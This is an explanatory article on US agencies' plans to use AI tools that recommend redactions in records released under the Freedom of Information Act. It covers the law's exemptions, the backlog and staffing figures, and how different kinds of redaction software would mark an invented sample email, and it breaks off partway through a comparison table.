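# The US plan to have AI recommend redactions in records released under the Freedom of Information Act

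## What is planned, and what the Freedom of Information Act requires

US federal agencies are adopting AI tools that read government records and recommend which passages to black out before the public sees them. People request these records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law that gives anyone a right to federal agency records unless an exemption applies. The Washington Post published an investigation of the plans on September 26, 2026. According to a summary of its findings in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026), Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a tool from Google, three other departments are using or building their own tools, and employees still review the software's recommendations. In a September 28 article for the technology site Engadget, *The US Government Plans To Use AI To Help Redact Documents*, Dent (2026)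 warned that agencies might end up withholding even more. A Bengali account of the Engadget article, *ঝক্কি কমাতে নথি সম্পাদনায় এআই ব্যবহার করবে মার্কিন সরকার* (2026), adds that the government says the software should cut processing time considerably and that staff will check its recommendations so that requesters get accurate and complete records.

Redaction means removing a passage from a record before releasing the rest, and under FOIA an agency needs a specific legal ground for each removal. The American Civil Liberties Union's technology project objected to the tools in a comment that FedScoop quoted in its coverage of Homeland Security's plans, saying that redaction is a nuanced and often disputed legal question and that AI is not ready for it. The nuance is evident in the text of the statute, while AI's readiness can be tested.

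### A request, from filing to lawsuit

According to the Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act Basics for New Federal Employees*, any person can file a request regardless of citizenship, and so can companies and organizations. They can ask for paper files, emails, audio or video. Sheffner's (2020) overview for the Congressional Research Service, *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, explains that requests go to executive branch agencies because the law does not cover Congress or the federal courts. Requesters must reasonably describe the records they want and follow the agency's published rules on procedure and fees. A House committee wrote in 1974 that a description is enough if an employee who knows the subject could find the record without unreasonable effort.

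The agency then searches for records. Courts ask only whether the search was reasonable, so an agency does not break the law merely by missing a document. The statute (5 U.S.C. 552, available on govinfo) defines a search as a review of records "manually or by automated means" to locate the ones that answer the request. It has no similar wording for the next step, reading those records for exempt material, so it neither expressly authorizes nor prohibits using software there.

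Traditionally, an employee redacts records by reading them, marking whatever an exemption covers and noting the exemption's number beside each mark. The new tools make a first pass at this job, and the employee accepts or rejects each mark. A large language model, which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can take an email and a description of an exemption, pick out the sentences that seem to fall under the exemption and give a reason for each.

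An agency has 20 working days from receiving a request to decide whether to comply, and must then immediately tell the requester what it decided and why. It can pause this period once to ask the requester for information, and also when it needs to settle a question about fees. In "unusual circumstances" it can give itself up to ten more working days by written notice. These circumstances are the need to collect records from field offices or other separate sites, to go through a large volume of separate records, or to consult another agency or another part of the same one. Requesters and agencies ask about the term "unusual circumstances" often enough that the federal FOIA ombudsman, the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), devoted a bulletin to it, *FOIA Terms of Art* (2026).

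An acknowledgment letter does not meet the deadline. Sheffner describes a 2013 opinion by then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that an agency must at least indicate within the time limit which documents it will produce and which exemptions it will claim. The documents can follow "promptly". An agency can hardly name its exemptions without reading the records, so it should do most of the reading for redaction within those 20 days. In fiscal year 2025, however, agencies took an average of 48.96 days to process even the requests they classed as simple, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026).

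Agencies released records only in part for 74.82 percent of the requests they reviewed against the exemptions that year. They released everything for 18.9 percent and refused everything for 6.28 percent. An agency must show how much it deleted and under which exemption, at the spot of the deletion if that is technically feasible, so the reader sees a black box with a code such as "(b)(6)" on or beside it. The agency can leave the code off if the code would itself reveal what the exemption protects. A denial must also give the names and titles or positions of the people responsible for it, and the statute makes no provision for listing software there.

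A requester who objects can appeal to the head of the agency, which must allow at least 90 days to file. The agency then has 20 working days to rule, although appeals in fiscal 2025 took 93.76 days on average. The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS) offers mediation. Requesters ordinarily have to appeal before they can sue in federal district court. If the agency misses its deadline, they can go straight to court, unless the agency responds, even late, before they sue. In court, the agency commonly defends its redactions with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld passage and the reason for withholding it.

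### The nine exemptions

The exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not by themselves require it to. The table lists each exemption with an example and its share of all the exemptions agencies cited in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice.

| Exemption | What it covers | Example | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified defense and foreign policy information | A secret estimate of another country's missile stocks | 0.21% |
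| 2 | Purely internal personnel rules and practices | Rules for staff parking | 0.11% |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | A tax return | 7.11% |
| 4 | Trade secrets, and privileged or confidential business information from outside the government | The formula for a coating | 0.68% |
| 5 | Internal memos and letters that a legal privilege protects | A lawyer's advice to the agency | 6.03% |
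| 6 | Personnel, medical and similar files, where release would clearly be an unwarranted invasion of privacy | An employee's medical record | 36.02% |
| 7 | Law enforcement records, where release threatens one of six harms | A witness's name in an investigative file | 49.82% |
| 8 | Reports on the supervision of financial institutions | A bank examiner's report | 0.02% |
| 9 | Geological and geophysical data about wells | A map of an oil well | 0.01% |

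Exemption 7 lists six harms, each with its own letter: interference with enforcement proceedings (A), loss of a fair trial (B), invasion of privacy (C), exposure of a confidential source (D), disclosure of investigative techniques (E) and danger to someone's life or safety (F). Nearly all citations of Exemption 7 are to 7(C) and 7(E), which make up 25.07 percent and 23.45 percent of all exemption citations.

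Exemptions 6 and 7(C), which protect personal privacy, together make up 61 percent of exemption citations. An agency can withhold information under Exemption 6 if release "would constitute a clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". Under 7(C), it is enough that release "could reasonably be expected to constitute" an unwarranted one. The second standard omits "clearly" and requires less certainty, so an agency can withhold a name in an investigative file more easily than the same name in a personnel file.

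Both exemptions depend on whether an invasion of privacy is "unwarranted", which means weighing the person's interest in privacy against the public's interest in release. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, a legal treatise that the department keeps up to date, has separate discussions of federal employees, public figures, people who have died and information that is already public. A private citizen's home address and the name of the official who approved a contract both identify a person, but the case for hiding the address is much stronger. A tool that finds every name on a page has identified possible redactions, but the two interests still have to be weighed for each one.

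Exemption 5 is even harder to identify from a record's text alone. It covers memos and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain by law, so the privileges of ordinary litigation also apply under FOIA. According to the Department of Justice's chapter on the exemption, agencies invoke three of them most often: the attorney-client privilege, the privilege for a lawyer's work product (roughly, what a lawyer prepares for litigation), and the deliberative process privilege. Legal advice tends to leave more visible clues than deliberation does, such as a lawyer's name in the address line. The deliberative process privilege protects the advice and recommendations that go into a government decision, partly so that officials will speak frankly. According to FOIA Wiki's *Deliberative Process Privilege*, the agency has to prove that a record is both "predecisional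 and deliberative", and the privilege expires when the record is 25 years old.

A memo can also lose this protection after it is written, if the decision-maker expressly cites it as the rationale for a decision or the agency comes to use it as the embodiment of its policy (Aponte, Rossini and Mulvey, 2023, *Exemption 5*). Neither changes the memo's text, so software given only the memo cannot detect that the protection is gone.

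Courts make fine distinctions within such material. In *Campaign Legal Center v. DOJ* (2022), the D.C. Circuit considered records about a Justice Department letter that requested a citizenship question on the census. The court allowed the department to withhold earlier drafts of the letter and upheld most of its redactions in the related emails. It sent the dispute over several other emails back to the lower court because the court record did not establish that they were predecisional and deliberative.

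Exemption 4 accounts for well under 1 percent of exemption citations. It protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a "person", a term that includes businesses. Whether a unit price in a contract is confidential depends largely on how the company treats such prices, which the contract may not show. A company can sue to stop the release of its information, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA case, so an agency that misapplies Exemption 4 can be sued by either the requester or the company.

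### Why an exemption is not enough

The statute requires an agency that deletes the exempt parts of a record to release "any reasonably segregable portion" that remains, a duty lawyers call segregability. Suppose a request turns up a one-page memo in which an engineer reports the depth of the cracks in a dam, recommends that the director put off repairs, and adds a colleague's personal phone number. The agency might claim Exemption 5 for the recommendation and Exemption 6 for the phone number, but it could not withhold the whole page because of those two passages. It would ordinarily release the date, the name of the dam and the measurements. In 1993 the Department of Justice reminded agencies that they had to look at individual portions of a record, and in 2016 Congress added that they must take "reasonable steps" to separate what they can release.

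The 2016 amendments also wrote the foreseeable harm standard into the law. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Statutory Reform Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* lists these amendments as the latest changes to the law. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* notes that the standard had a forerunner in a 2009 memorandum by Attorney General Eric Holder. An agency may now withhold information only if it "reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest protected by an exemption", or if another law forbids release. For most passages, the reviewer must therefore decide both whether an exemption applies and whether release would cause the kind of harm that the exemption exists to prevent.

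If the director is still considering the engineer's recommendation, the agency can plausibly argue that publishing it would make engineers more guarded. If she decided nine years ago and the dam has since come down, the passage may still be predecisional and deliberative, but the agency will struggle to say what harm releasing it would cause. Aponte and colleagues stress that the analysis has to fit the context and cannot be general or speculative. This seems to me the hardest part of the law to hand to software, because the answer depends mostly on facts outside the document.

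The D.C. Circuit applied the standard in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021). The FBI had used the names of news organizations in a ruse to identify a person who had threatened to bomb his school, and press groups asked for the records. The trial judge let the bureau withhold dozens of documents as deliberative and accepted that release would probably harm its future deliberations. The appeals court upheld part of that ruling and reversed the rest.

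If a dispute reaches court, the statute puts the burden on the agency "to sustain its action", so the requester does not have to prove that a redaction is wrong. The judge considers the matter afresh and can read the disputed records in private. In one case, the Justice Department tried to withhold as deliberative nearly all of a memorandum that urged Attorney General William Barr to conclude that President Trump had not obstructed justice. As the D.C. Circuit (2022) recounts, the trial judge found that the department had not carried its burden and ordered it to release the memorandum in full. When an employee accepts a recommended redaction, the agency takes on the same burden, whether or not the software supplied a good reason.

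### Over-redaction and under-redaction

A reviewer can over-redact, by withholding information that the law requires the agency to release, or under-redact, by releasing information that the agency should have withheld, such as a victim's name. Most exemptions are optional, so an agency may choose to release an exempt passage. The release is a mistake if another law forbids it or if it causes the harm the exemption was meant to prevent.

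Over-redaction harms the requester and everyone else who would have learned something from the record, such as a reporter's readers, a veteran's family or voters. It is also hard to detect from outside the agency, because the requester sees only a blacked-out passage and an exemption code. The requester has to decide whether to spend months on an appeal without knowing what was removed.

Under-redaction mostly harms those who never filed a request, such as witnesses, patients, informants, crime victims, and companies whose rivals can read the file. Many of them learn of the release only after it has happened, when no appeal can undo the disclosure. FOIA's remedies are largely for requesters, so the people and companies exposed rely on the reviewer to catch the error before release.

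A single release can redact too much in some places and too little in others. Yildirim cites the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which the department published under a separate act of Congress, not in response to a FOIA request. Representative Jamie Raskin complained of "tons of completely unnecessary redactions" in them, while other passages exposed information about victims. Redacting more text throughout the files would have protected more of the victims but also added to the unnecessary redactions.

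Delay also does harm, and the best argument for the tools is that they could reduce it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, Adam Marshall, who has spent more than a decade litigating requests for journalists, writes that many reporters have given up on FOIA for anything with a shorter deadline than a book. He sums up the law's core values as disclosing as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. For a reporter on deadline, a record that arrives a year late is not much better than one with every line blacked out. A tool that shortens the wait helps that reporter, as long as it doesn't mark more for redaction than the law allows.

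## Which agencies are using AI to recommend redactions, and why now

The Washington Post's investigation named four agencies. According to Yildirim's summary, Customs and Border Protection was still acquiring its tool from Google. The Interior Department was using tools from Microsoft, and the Department of Justice was using tools from Veritone, an AI company. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was developing a tool named FRED with an unnamed contractor. Yildirim adds that AI use will grow gradually across FOIA operations.

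### What the four agencies have

Customs and Border Protection belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which received 60 percent of all federal FOIA requests in fiscal 2025 and held half of the overdue ones, according to the Department of Justice. A redaction tool used across Homeland Security would therefore affect more requesters than one at any other department. In its 2025 FOIA report, covered by FedScoop, Homeland Security had 245,572 requests still open and expected to launch "additional automation tools this coming year". That phrase is too general to show whether the Google tool is one of them.

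Yildirim names the suppliers for Interior and Justice but not the products, so it is unclear what kind of software they use. Microsoft sells both software that finds and sorts records and general AI assistants that can read a memo and comment on it. Justice holds recordings and video as well as documents. Software that blurs faces in a video raises fewer legal questions than software that proposes withholding a paragraph of advice under Exemption 5.

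HHS has described a pilot in more detail. *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026) covered it on November 30, and HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* describes the steps. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which HHS uses instead of "AI" without explaining why.) The system takes in records in many formats, identifies duplicates, and helps staff decide which records answer the request. It then proposes redactions to protect privacy, commercial information or trade secrets, or "for other reasons consistent with the statute". HHS does not specify whether the other reasons include the deliberative process privilege, which is much harder for software to judge.

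The software does the first level of review, giving a reason for each decision and referring to agency guidance and the requirements of the case. Analysts do the second level, and HHS states that they review and approve every suggestion. The department reports an error rate below 5 percent while processing well over a thousand pages an hour. It recently connected the pilot to its record systems so that FOIA staff can also use it to search them directly.

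The pilot may be FRED, which comes from the same department, does the same kind of work, and made the news two months after the Post's article. But HHS mentions neither FRED nor a contractor in the overview, and parts of the department build their own FOIA software. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, for example, added an automated timer to its FOIA workload system, according to the Department of Justice's *Summary of Agency Chief FOIA Officer Reports for 2025*. The pilot and FRED could easily be separate projects.

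In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Marshall lists Homeland Security, the National Archives, State and Justice among the other agencies that have "dabbled" in AI for FOIA. Their uses of AI vary widely. State, for example, has used machine learning to help declassify old diplomatic cables.

### How widespread the use is

The usual figure for government-wide use is 18.6 percent of agencies, but it covers AI used to help find records, not to redact them. It comes from OGIS's *Assessing Freedom of Information Act Compliance* (2025), an analysis of the National Archives' yearly survey of federal record-keeping. Of the 269 respondents subject to FOIA, 50 said they used AI or machine learning to index, catalog or organize records "to aid in searching for and retrieving" them, 209 said they did not and 10 did not know.

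OGIS summarized the answers as use "in FOIA processing", which sounds broader than the question the agencies answered. The 50 would include an agency that sorts its email archive with machine learning but redacts every page by hand, while an agency that used AI only to recommend redactions could truthfully have answered no. The figure also counts agencies rather than requests, so a commission with a dozen employees counts the same as a large part of Homeland Security. The agencies answered between January and March 2025, so the figure may be out of date.

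A newer figure should follow, because the National Archives and Records Administration asked the same question in its 2025 survey. It also asked agencies that answered yes to describe their use, so the answers could show how many now use AI for redaction. The 18.6 percent figure still appears in OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

Since 2023, the Department of Justice has required agencies that receive more than 50 requests to report whether they use technology such as machine learning "to conduct searches or make redactions". Volunteers for MuckRock, a news site that helps people file records requests, went through the answers from 2023 and 2024, but a yes could mean either searches or redactions. In its summary of the 2025 reports, the department writes that "many agencies" were using or exploring advanced technology, but it gives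 no count. None of its three examples involves redaction. They are a portal where people ask a financial regulator to keep their information confidential, the Medicare agency's timer, and identity-checking software at the Treasury.

Older kinds of software are much more common. In the National Archives survey, 73.6 percent of agencies reported using e-discovery tools, which find and sort electronic records, for FOIA requests or lawsuits. OGIS found that the FOIA office used licenses or tools from other offices in 57.2 percent of these agencies and bought its own in 14.4 percent. Because FOIA offices often use software their departments already pay for, a company can reach them easily by adding AI to those products.

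Other agencies may have to wait. The Defense Department told the Justice Department that its components struggle to adopt modern technology because of limited funds, old systems, too few staff and platforms that do not work together. Several agencies also reported lacking dedicated IT staff.

The government has also been looking for suppliers. The FOIA Advisory Committee, whose members include officials and requesters, recommended in its 2022–2024 term that agencies publish requests for information about AI tools. By September 2025, the technology committee of the Chief FOIA Officers Council was drafting one. The technology committee also helped organize a virtual showcase, scheduled for May 12 to 14, 2026, where FOIA staff would look at new tools, including AI, according to FOIA Advisor, a site that covers the law. Yildirim notes that the General Services Administration (GSA) launched a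 suite called USAi in 2025 to speed up agencies' adoption of AI in general.

### More requests and fewer people

Agencies received a record 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice. That was 13.7 percent more than the previous year and about 2.4 times the 713,168 received in fiscal 2015. Agencies also processed a record 1,635,055 requests, but this was about 72,000 fewer than they received. The backlog of requests still open after the legal deadline rose from 267,056 to a record 339,671.

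Meanwhile, the number of full-time-equivalent FOIA staff fell by 14 percent, from 5,628 to 4,823, with part-time FOIA work counted proportionally. Agencies processed about 339 requests per person, up from 266 the year before. At that rate, agencies could have handled the extra 72,000 requests with about 213 more people, far fewer than the 805 they had just lost. This estimate is rough because the requests left over at the end of a year are probably harder than average.

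Marshall argues that the government would be falling behind even if its FOIA resources had stayed constant, because agencies receive more requests and keep far more records than they used to. Figures from fiscal 2024, before the cuts, support him. Agencies had 684 more full-time staff that year than the year before, and the backlog still grew by a third.

AI may be adding to the number of requests. David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, estimated that at least 29 percent of requests to the Department of Education in July were written at least partly by AI, up from almost none before 2025 (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests*, 2026). The estimate covers only one department in one month, and it doesn't show how many of the requests are additional, since some people who used AI would have written a request anyway.

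Data companies request records in bulk from thousands of agencies and use AI to turn them into leads for businesses that want to sell to governments. Two of them, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send roughly 180,000 requests a year, and a third, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day. But Newsroom America's examples of overwhelmed offices are local. The clerk of Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, used to get a request from SmartProcure about once a year and now gets one every quarter, plus requests from other companies at least monthly. Chautauqua County, New York, hired a paralegal after the number of requests it received doubled.

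Even if NationGraph files only on working days, the volume it claims exceeds the total for all federal agencies, so most of its requests must go to states, counties and towns. Homeland Security alone accounted for 107,961 of the 205,765 additional federal requests. Companies looking for sales leads would have reason to write to many agencies, so they seem unlikely to explain most of the federal increase.

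During Sunshine Week, the annual campaign for open government, the Justice Department blamed a "small group of requestors" for forcing agencies to divert limited resources. E Pluribus Unum's *Department of Justice misleads Americans about the true causes and costs* (2026) calls this explanation "transparently misleading". The department's annual summary doesn't resolve the dispute, because it breaks requests down by agency and not by requester.

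### Whether staff cuts explain the backlog

Jones (2026), reporting for the Washington Post in March, found that government lawyers had blamed staffing cuts for missed deadlines in 26 of the 339 active FOIA lawsuits the Post reviewed. The lawyers represented at least 13 agencies and departments. An agency asking a judge for more time has a motive to plead a staff shortage, but admitting that the government's own cuts left it unable to obey the law is embarrassing, which makes the explanation more credible. The cuts may also have contributed to delays in the other 313 cases without anyone telling the court.

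OGIS's broader figures cover the 15 cabinet departments and ten other agencies, which together lost 16 percent of their FOIA staff while their backlogs grew 27 percent. The table lists the departments in the Post's findings, followed by five agencies that show how much the pattern varies.

| Department or agency | FOIA staff, 2024 | FOIA staff, 2025 | Change | Backlog, 2024 | Backlog, 2025 | Change |
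|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 787 | 548 | −30% | 141,420 | 168,505 | +19% |
| Interior | 133 | 108 | −19% | 4,412 | 4,576 | +4% |
| Justice | 446 | 413 | −7% | 21,567 | 29,308 | +36% |
| HHS | 406 | 333 | −18% | 12,685 | 18,360 | +45% |
| GSA | 20 | 14 | −33% | 354 | 945 | +167% |
| Treasury | 196 | 120 | −39% | 2,791 | 2,781 | −0.4% |
| Office of Personnel Management | 12 | 11 | −8% | 212 | 1,652 | +679% |
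| NASA | 11 | 12 | +9% | 39 | 111 | +185% |
| National Science Foundation | 5 | 8 | +60% | 784 | 220 | −72% |

Backlogs did not grow in proportion to staff losses. Cuts appear to have caused delays at GSA, which lost a third of its FOIA staff and whose backlog rose 167 percent. Treasury lost an even larger share of its staff, but its backlog hardly changed. It may have received fewer or simpler requests, or closed more of them without reviewing any records. The Office of Personnel Management lost only one person, and its backlog grew nearly eightfold. It manages the federal workforce, so it probably received many more requests than usual in a year of mass departures. NASA gained a person and its backlog still grew, though it was small enough that a few dozen more requests made a large percentage increase.

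Of the 25 agencies in OGIS's data, 20 lost staff, and the backlog grew at all of those except Treasury. The median increase was 84 percent at the seven agencies that lost 30 percent or more of their staff, compared with about 40 percent at the 13 with smaller losses. Four agencies gained staff, and three of those reduced their backlogs. I think the cuts made delays worse at most agencies, but that an agency's staff losses don't reliably predict how far behind it fell.

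Some of the data is also dubious. The Small Business Administration reported going from 191 to 287 FOIA staff while its backlog fell 73 percent, which would make it one of the best examples of more staff reducing a backlog. But it also reported spending $12,736 on processing requests for the year, or about $44 per staff member, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

Headcounts also don't measure the loss of experience. OGIS writes that many experienced FOIA professionals left the government in fiscal 2025. NOTUS, a news site that covers Washington, reported that President Trump fired Bobak Talebian two months after taking office. Talebian ran the Justice Department office that advises every other agency on complying with FOIA. A new employee might benefit more than a veteran from software that suggests an exemption and gives a reason, but would also be less likely to notice when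 the reason is bad.

### How much of the delay comes from review

Redaction tools can speed up only part of the process. HHS writes that manual tasks were bottlenecks and caused significant delays in its review, which is plausible for a department that handles large files. The Department of Justice publishes how long requests take across the government, but not how much of that time is spent searching, consulting, reviewing or waiting for someone to start, so the available figures give only a rough idea of how long each step takes.

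Agencies closed 49.56 percent of the requests they processed in fiscal 2025 without making any decision about exemptions. Almost 30 percent of all requests ended because the agency found no records, another 8 percent were improper requests, and 3 percent were duplicates. A redaction tool doesn't directly help with any of these, although better search software might help when an agency finds no records. Still, the remaining half probably takes much more than half of the work, since an employee can close a duplicate in minutes but may need weeks to read a thousand pages of email.

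Consultation between agencies affects few requests but can hold them up for a long time. Agencies sent each other records for an opinion 8,117 times in fiscal 2025, compared with 1.7 million requests. At the end of the year, 4,124 consultations were pending, about six months' work at the rate agencies completed them. The count leaves out conversations within an agency, such as a FOIA officer asking a program office to explain a memo, and software cannot make the program office answer sooner.

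Some delays come from administrative steps, such as deciding whether to waive a requester's fees. The Medicare agency took an average of 71 days to make that decision in fiscal 2023 and 9 days in fiscal 2024, after it began using an automated timer that tracks deadlines but does not read documents. Poor record-keeping also adds work. In the National Archives survey, 46.6 percent of respondents had responded to a FOIA request by finding records they should already have disposed of under their own schedules. Once someone requests such a record, the agency has to process it like any other.

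How much a tool reduces the backlog depends mostly on the share of staff time spent on review. Suppose employees in a FOIA office spend 60 percent of their hours reading and marking records, and a tool halves that time, even after they have checked its recommendations. The office saves 30 percent of its hours and can process about 43 percent more requests. If review takes only 20 percent of their hours, the same tool lets them process about 11 percent more. An office that had lost 14 percent of its staff, the government-wide figure, could process far more requests than before the loss in the first case, but fewer in the second. Before buying a tool, an agency can measure its own share by having staff record their hours for a few weeks.

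Faster review could also shift the backlog from requests to appeals instead of reducing it. Agencies received 59 percent more appeals in fiscal 2025 than the year before, and the backlog of appeals more than doubled, from 5,382 to 11,652. If a tool helps an agency issue more decisions and requesters appeal them at the same rate, the number of appeals will rise further. A tool that redacts too much would give requesters more reason to appeal.

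## How software turns a document into recommended redactions

Before marking anything, a redaction tool takes in the documents the agency's search found, such as emails, attachments, spreadsheets and scans. It extracts the text and records where each word sits on the page so that it can later draw boxes in the right place. Mistakes in these early steps carry through to the marks. Spreadsheets are awkward because one cell may hold a single number and the next a long narrative. HHS says its pilot reviewed 17,457 cells in two and a half minutes and, in another case, 231,457 cells in "a few days", some of which held narratives of more than 1,100 words.

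A scanned page is an image, so the software needs optical character recognition (OCR) to convert it to text, and the results can be poor. In *A case study in PDF forensics*, written for the PDF Association, an industry body, Wyatt (2025) examined a sample of the Justice Department's Epstein files and found that the text extracted from a photographed handwritten sign was largely wrong. If OCR reads an 8 in a Social Security number as a B, a search for nine digits will miss the number, but anyone who opens the released page can still read it.

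The software then removes duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find, but email threads take more work because each reply usually repeats the messages before it. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Marshall considers sorting and de-duplication low-risk uses of AI because the software is good at them and errors do little damage. But if the software misses a duplicate email and different employees review the two copies, a requester may find in one copy what the agency blacked out in the other.

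The software then helps decide which records answer the request. Agencies have long used keywords for this, and they still argue with requesters over which ones to use. *FOIA's Future* (Baron and Wilczek, 2026) quotes a 2018 opinion in which a court reminded an agency that FOIA requests "are not a game of Battleship". Lawyers in civil suits often use technology-assisted review instead, which a federal court first endorsed in 2012. People label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from the labels and sorts the rest.

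The FOIA division of Customs and Border Protection already uses software of this kind, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. The platform, RelativityOne, learns from reviewers' decisions and can then "independently" tag documents as relevant or not. A document wrongly tagged as irrelevant is harder to notice than a wrong redaction, because the requester receives neither the page nor a black box showing that something was withheld.

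### Four ways to mark a passage

The remaining records go on to be marked. Here is an invented email from an analyst at a health agency to her director:

> Maria Ostrow, a retired ferry captain on Tern Island (SSN 987-65-4320), wrote that her replacement oxygen machine came 19 days late. Assistant Secretary Helen Brandt approved the delivery contract in 2023. Corvane Medical charges us $412 a machine. We had 230 similar complaints last year. I recommend that we drop Corvane and require delivery within five days. The contract expires on September 30.

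A reporter requests the email while the agency is still deciding what to do about Corvane.

The simplest method is to search for text that matches a fixed pattern. For a Social Security number, the pattern is three digits, two digits and four digits, separated by hyphens. It finds Ostrow's number and nothing else in the email. Someone could add a pattern for dollar amounts, but it would catch every salary, fine and budget figure in the file along with the $412. Baron and Wilczek write that agencies have for some time been able to buy software that adequately redacts Social Security, passport and telephone numbers. The method is fast, and it is easy to explain why it marked something, but it fails on anything without a regular form. Arunagiri, Khan and colleagues point out in *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) that each new way of phrasing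 the same sensitive content needs its own pattern, and an analyst can phrase a recommendation in many ways.

Name recognition uses a program trained on text in which the names of people, places and organizations, and often dates and sums of money, have been labeled by hand. It would mark Maria Ostrow, Tern Island, Helen Brandt and Corvane Medical, and perhaps the $412. It would label Ostrow and Brandt the same way, as persons. It would leave "a retired ferry captain" unmarked, although on a small island that could identify Ostrow as surely as her name does. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, acknowledge in a footnote that some names don't identify the person who needs protection and that some identifying phrases aren't names. They call details such as a job, a nationality or a date of birth "quasi identifiers", which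 may single someone out only in combination.

Brandt's name should usually stay, since the public's interest in knowing who approved a government contract outweighs her slight interest in privacy. An agency might have grounds to withhold an official's name if releasing it would expose her to threats, but this email contains no sign of such a risk.

HHS's account of its pilot shows how easily a tool's results can hide the redaction of names that should be released. In one test the system made 148,813 redactions on 13,089 pages, more than 11 per page. HHS reports that on the pages staff checked, "not a single name, personal address, or identifying number was left unredacted". It does not specify what kind of records these were. That would be a good result for patient files, but in emails between officials it would mean that the tool had also removed the names of everyone who made a decision.

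### Learning from past redactions

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories after training on examples. For redaction, the examples are sentences or paragraphs from old records, each labeled to show whether a reviewer withheld it. In training, the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. It then scores each new sentence and marks those above a cut-off that the agency chooses. A classifier can learn the wording of advice without anyone describing it, so it would probably mark the analyst's recommendation.

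The program's other recommendations depend on the reviewers it learned from. If they were short of time and blacked out every name and any whole paragraph that contained a recommendation, they would have labeled Brandt's name and the number of complaints as exempt. The program has no separate knowledge of the law, so it would repeat both habits, much faster. If the agency then tested it against more of its own old redactions, each copied mistake would count as a correct answer. Few requesters appeal, so most of the original mistakes would remain uncorrected in the training data.

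Critics of the tools have focused on this danger. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that automating redaction "almost guarantees" over-redaction at Homeland Security, because AI trained on existing responses will reflect the tendency to withhold too much. Marshall made a similar point in MuckRock's *Two years of government reports hint at future of AI in FOIA*. The State Department has already built a tool this way, training its model for declassifying diplomatic cables on earlier human decisions.

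Classifiers can also learn the habits of individuals. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, note that in earlier research on the deliberative process privilege, a classifier's performance varied depending on which official's records or which reviewer's decisions it was trained on. Having an agency's lawyers correct the old decisions before training would help, but they would have to reread many records. Kunkler's warning is persuasive for a classifier trained on uncorrected files, but it applies less directly to a large language model, which doesn't need the agency's old redactions.

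### Giving a language model the rules

A large language model works from written instructions, which can include the text of an exemption, the agency's guidance, and notes on the case. Arunagiri and colleagues at the IT company Mphasis built a system in which the user writes redaction rules in ordinary language. The model goes through the document in segments, replaces whatever the rules cover, and provides an explanation and the relevant rule for each redaction. To change what counts as sensitive, the user rewrites a rule, whereas a classifier would need new training data.

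Larooij and Graus tested language models on applying the deliberative process privilege to sentences from Clinton White House records. Their simplest prompt asked whether a sentence would be "considered deliberative under FOIA exemption 5". A longer prompt had the model first work through whether a final decision was still to come and whether the sentence expressed an opinion or a fact. In their data, a suggestion to announce an expansion of AmeriCorps, the national service program, counts as deliberative, while a survey finding that up to 20,000 prisoners may be receiving benefits improperly does not.

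The same distinction applies to the invented email. "I recommend that we drop Corvane" is advice on an open question. The 230 complaints and the contract's expiry date are facts, and the agency should usually release them, even though they appear on either side of the advice, because it has a duty to release segregable material. Agencies can sometimes withhold facts, for instance when the author's selection of them would reveal the advice, but a plain count of complaints is unlikely to do that.

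Instructions make a large difference. With better prompts and some difficult examples, the smaller of the two models that Larooij and Graus tested caught 80 percent of the deliberative sentences, up from 46 percent, though more of its marks were also wrong. However, examples bring back some of the classifier's problem, because if an agency uses its own excessive redactions as examples, the model may well imitate them.

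A language model also lacks any fact that is missing from both the text and the instructions. The email doesn't show whether Corvane keeps its price confidential, which Exemption 4 depends on, or whether the director has since made her decision. Someone could supply both facts in a case note. The model may not receive even a fact that appears elsewhere in the same record. Larooij and Graus gave their models one sentence at a time, and the Mphasis system splits documents into fixed-length segments, so a model processing the advice on page 9 might not have the line on page 1 that announces the final decision.

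Agencies also have to consider where the model runs. Larooij and Graus argue that sending unreviewed records to an outside company's cloud service is often legally or politically untenable. They chose their smaller model partly because it can run on a single ordinary graphics card.

The table shows what each method would plausibly do with the email, assuming that the classifier was trained on the decisions of the hurried reviewers described above and that the language model was given guidance on officials' names and indirect identifiers.

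| Passage | Fixed patterns | Name recognition | Classifier | Language model | Proper result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | Marks | Leaves | Marks | Marks | Withhold, Exemption 6 |
| Maria Ostrow | Leaves | Marks | Marks | Marks | Withhold, Exemption 6 |
| "a retired ferry captain on Tern Island" | Leaves | Marks the island only | Probably marks the island only | May mark all of it | Withhold enough to protect Ostrow |
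| Helen Brandt | Leaves | Marks | Marks | Leaves | Release |
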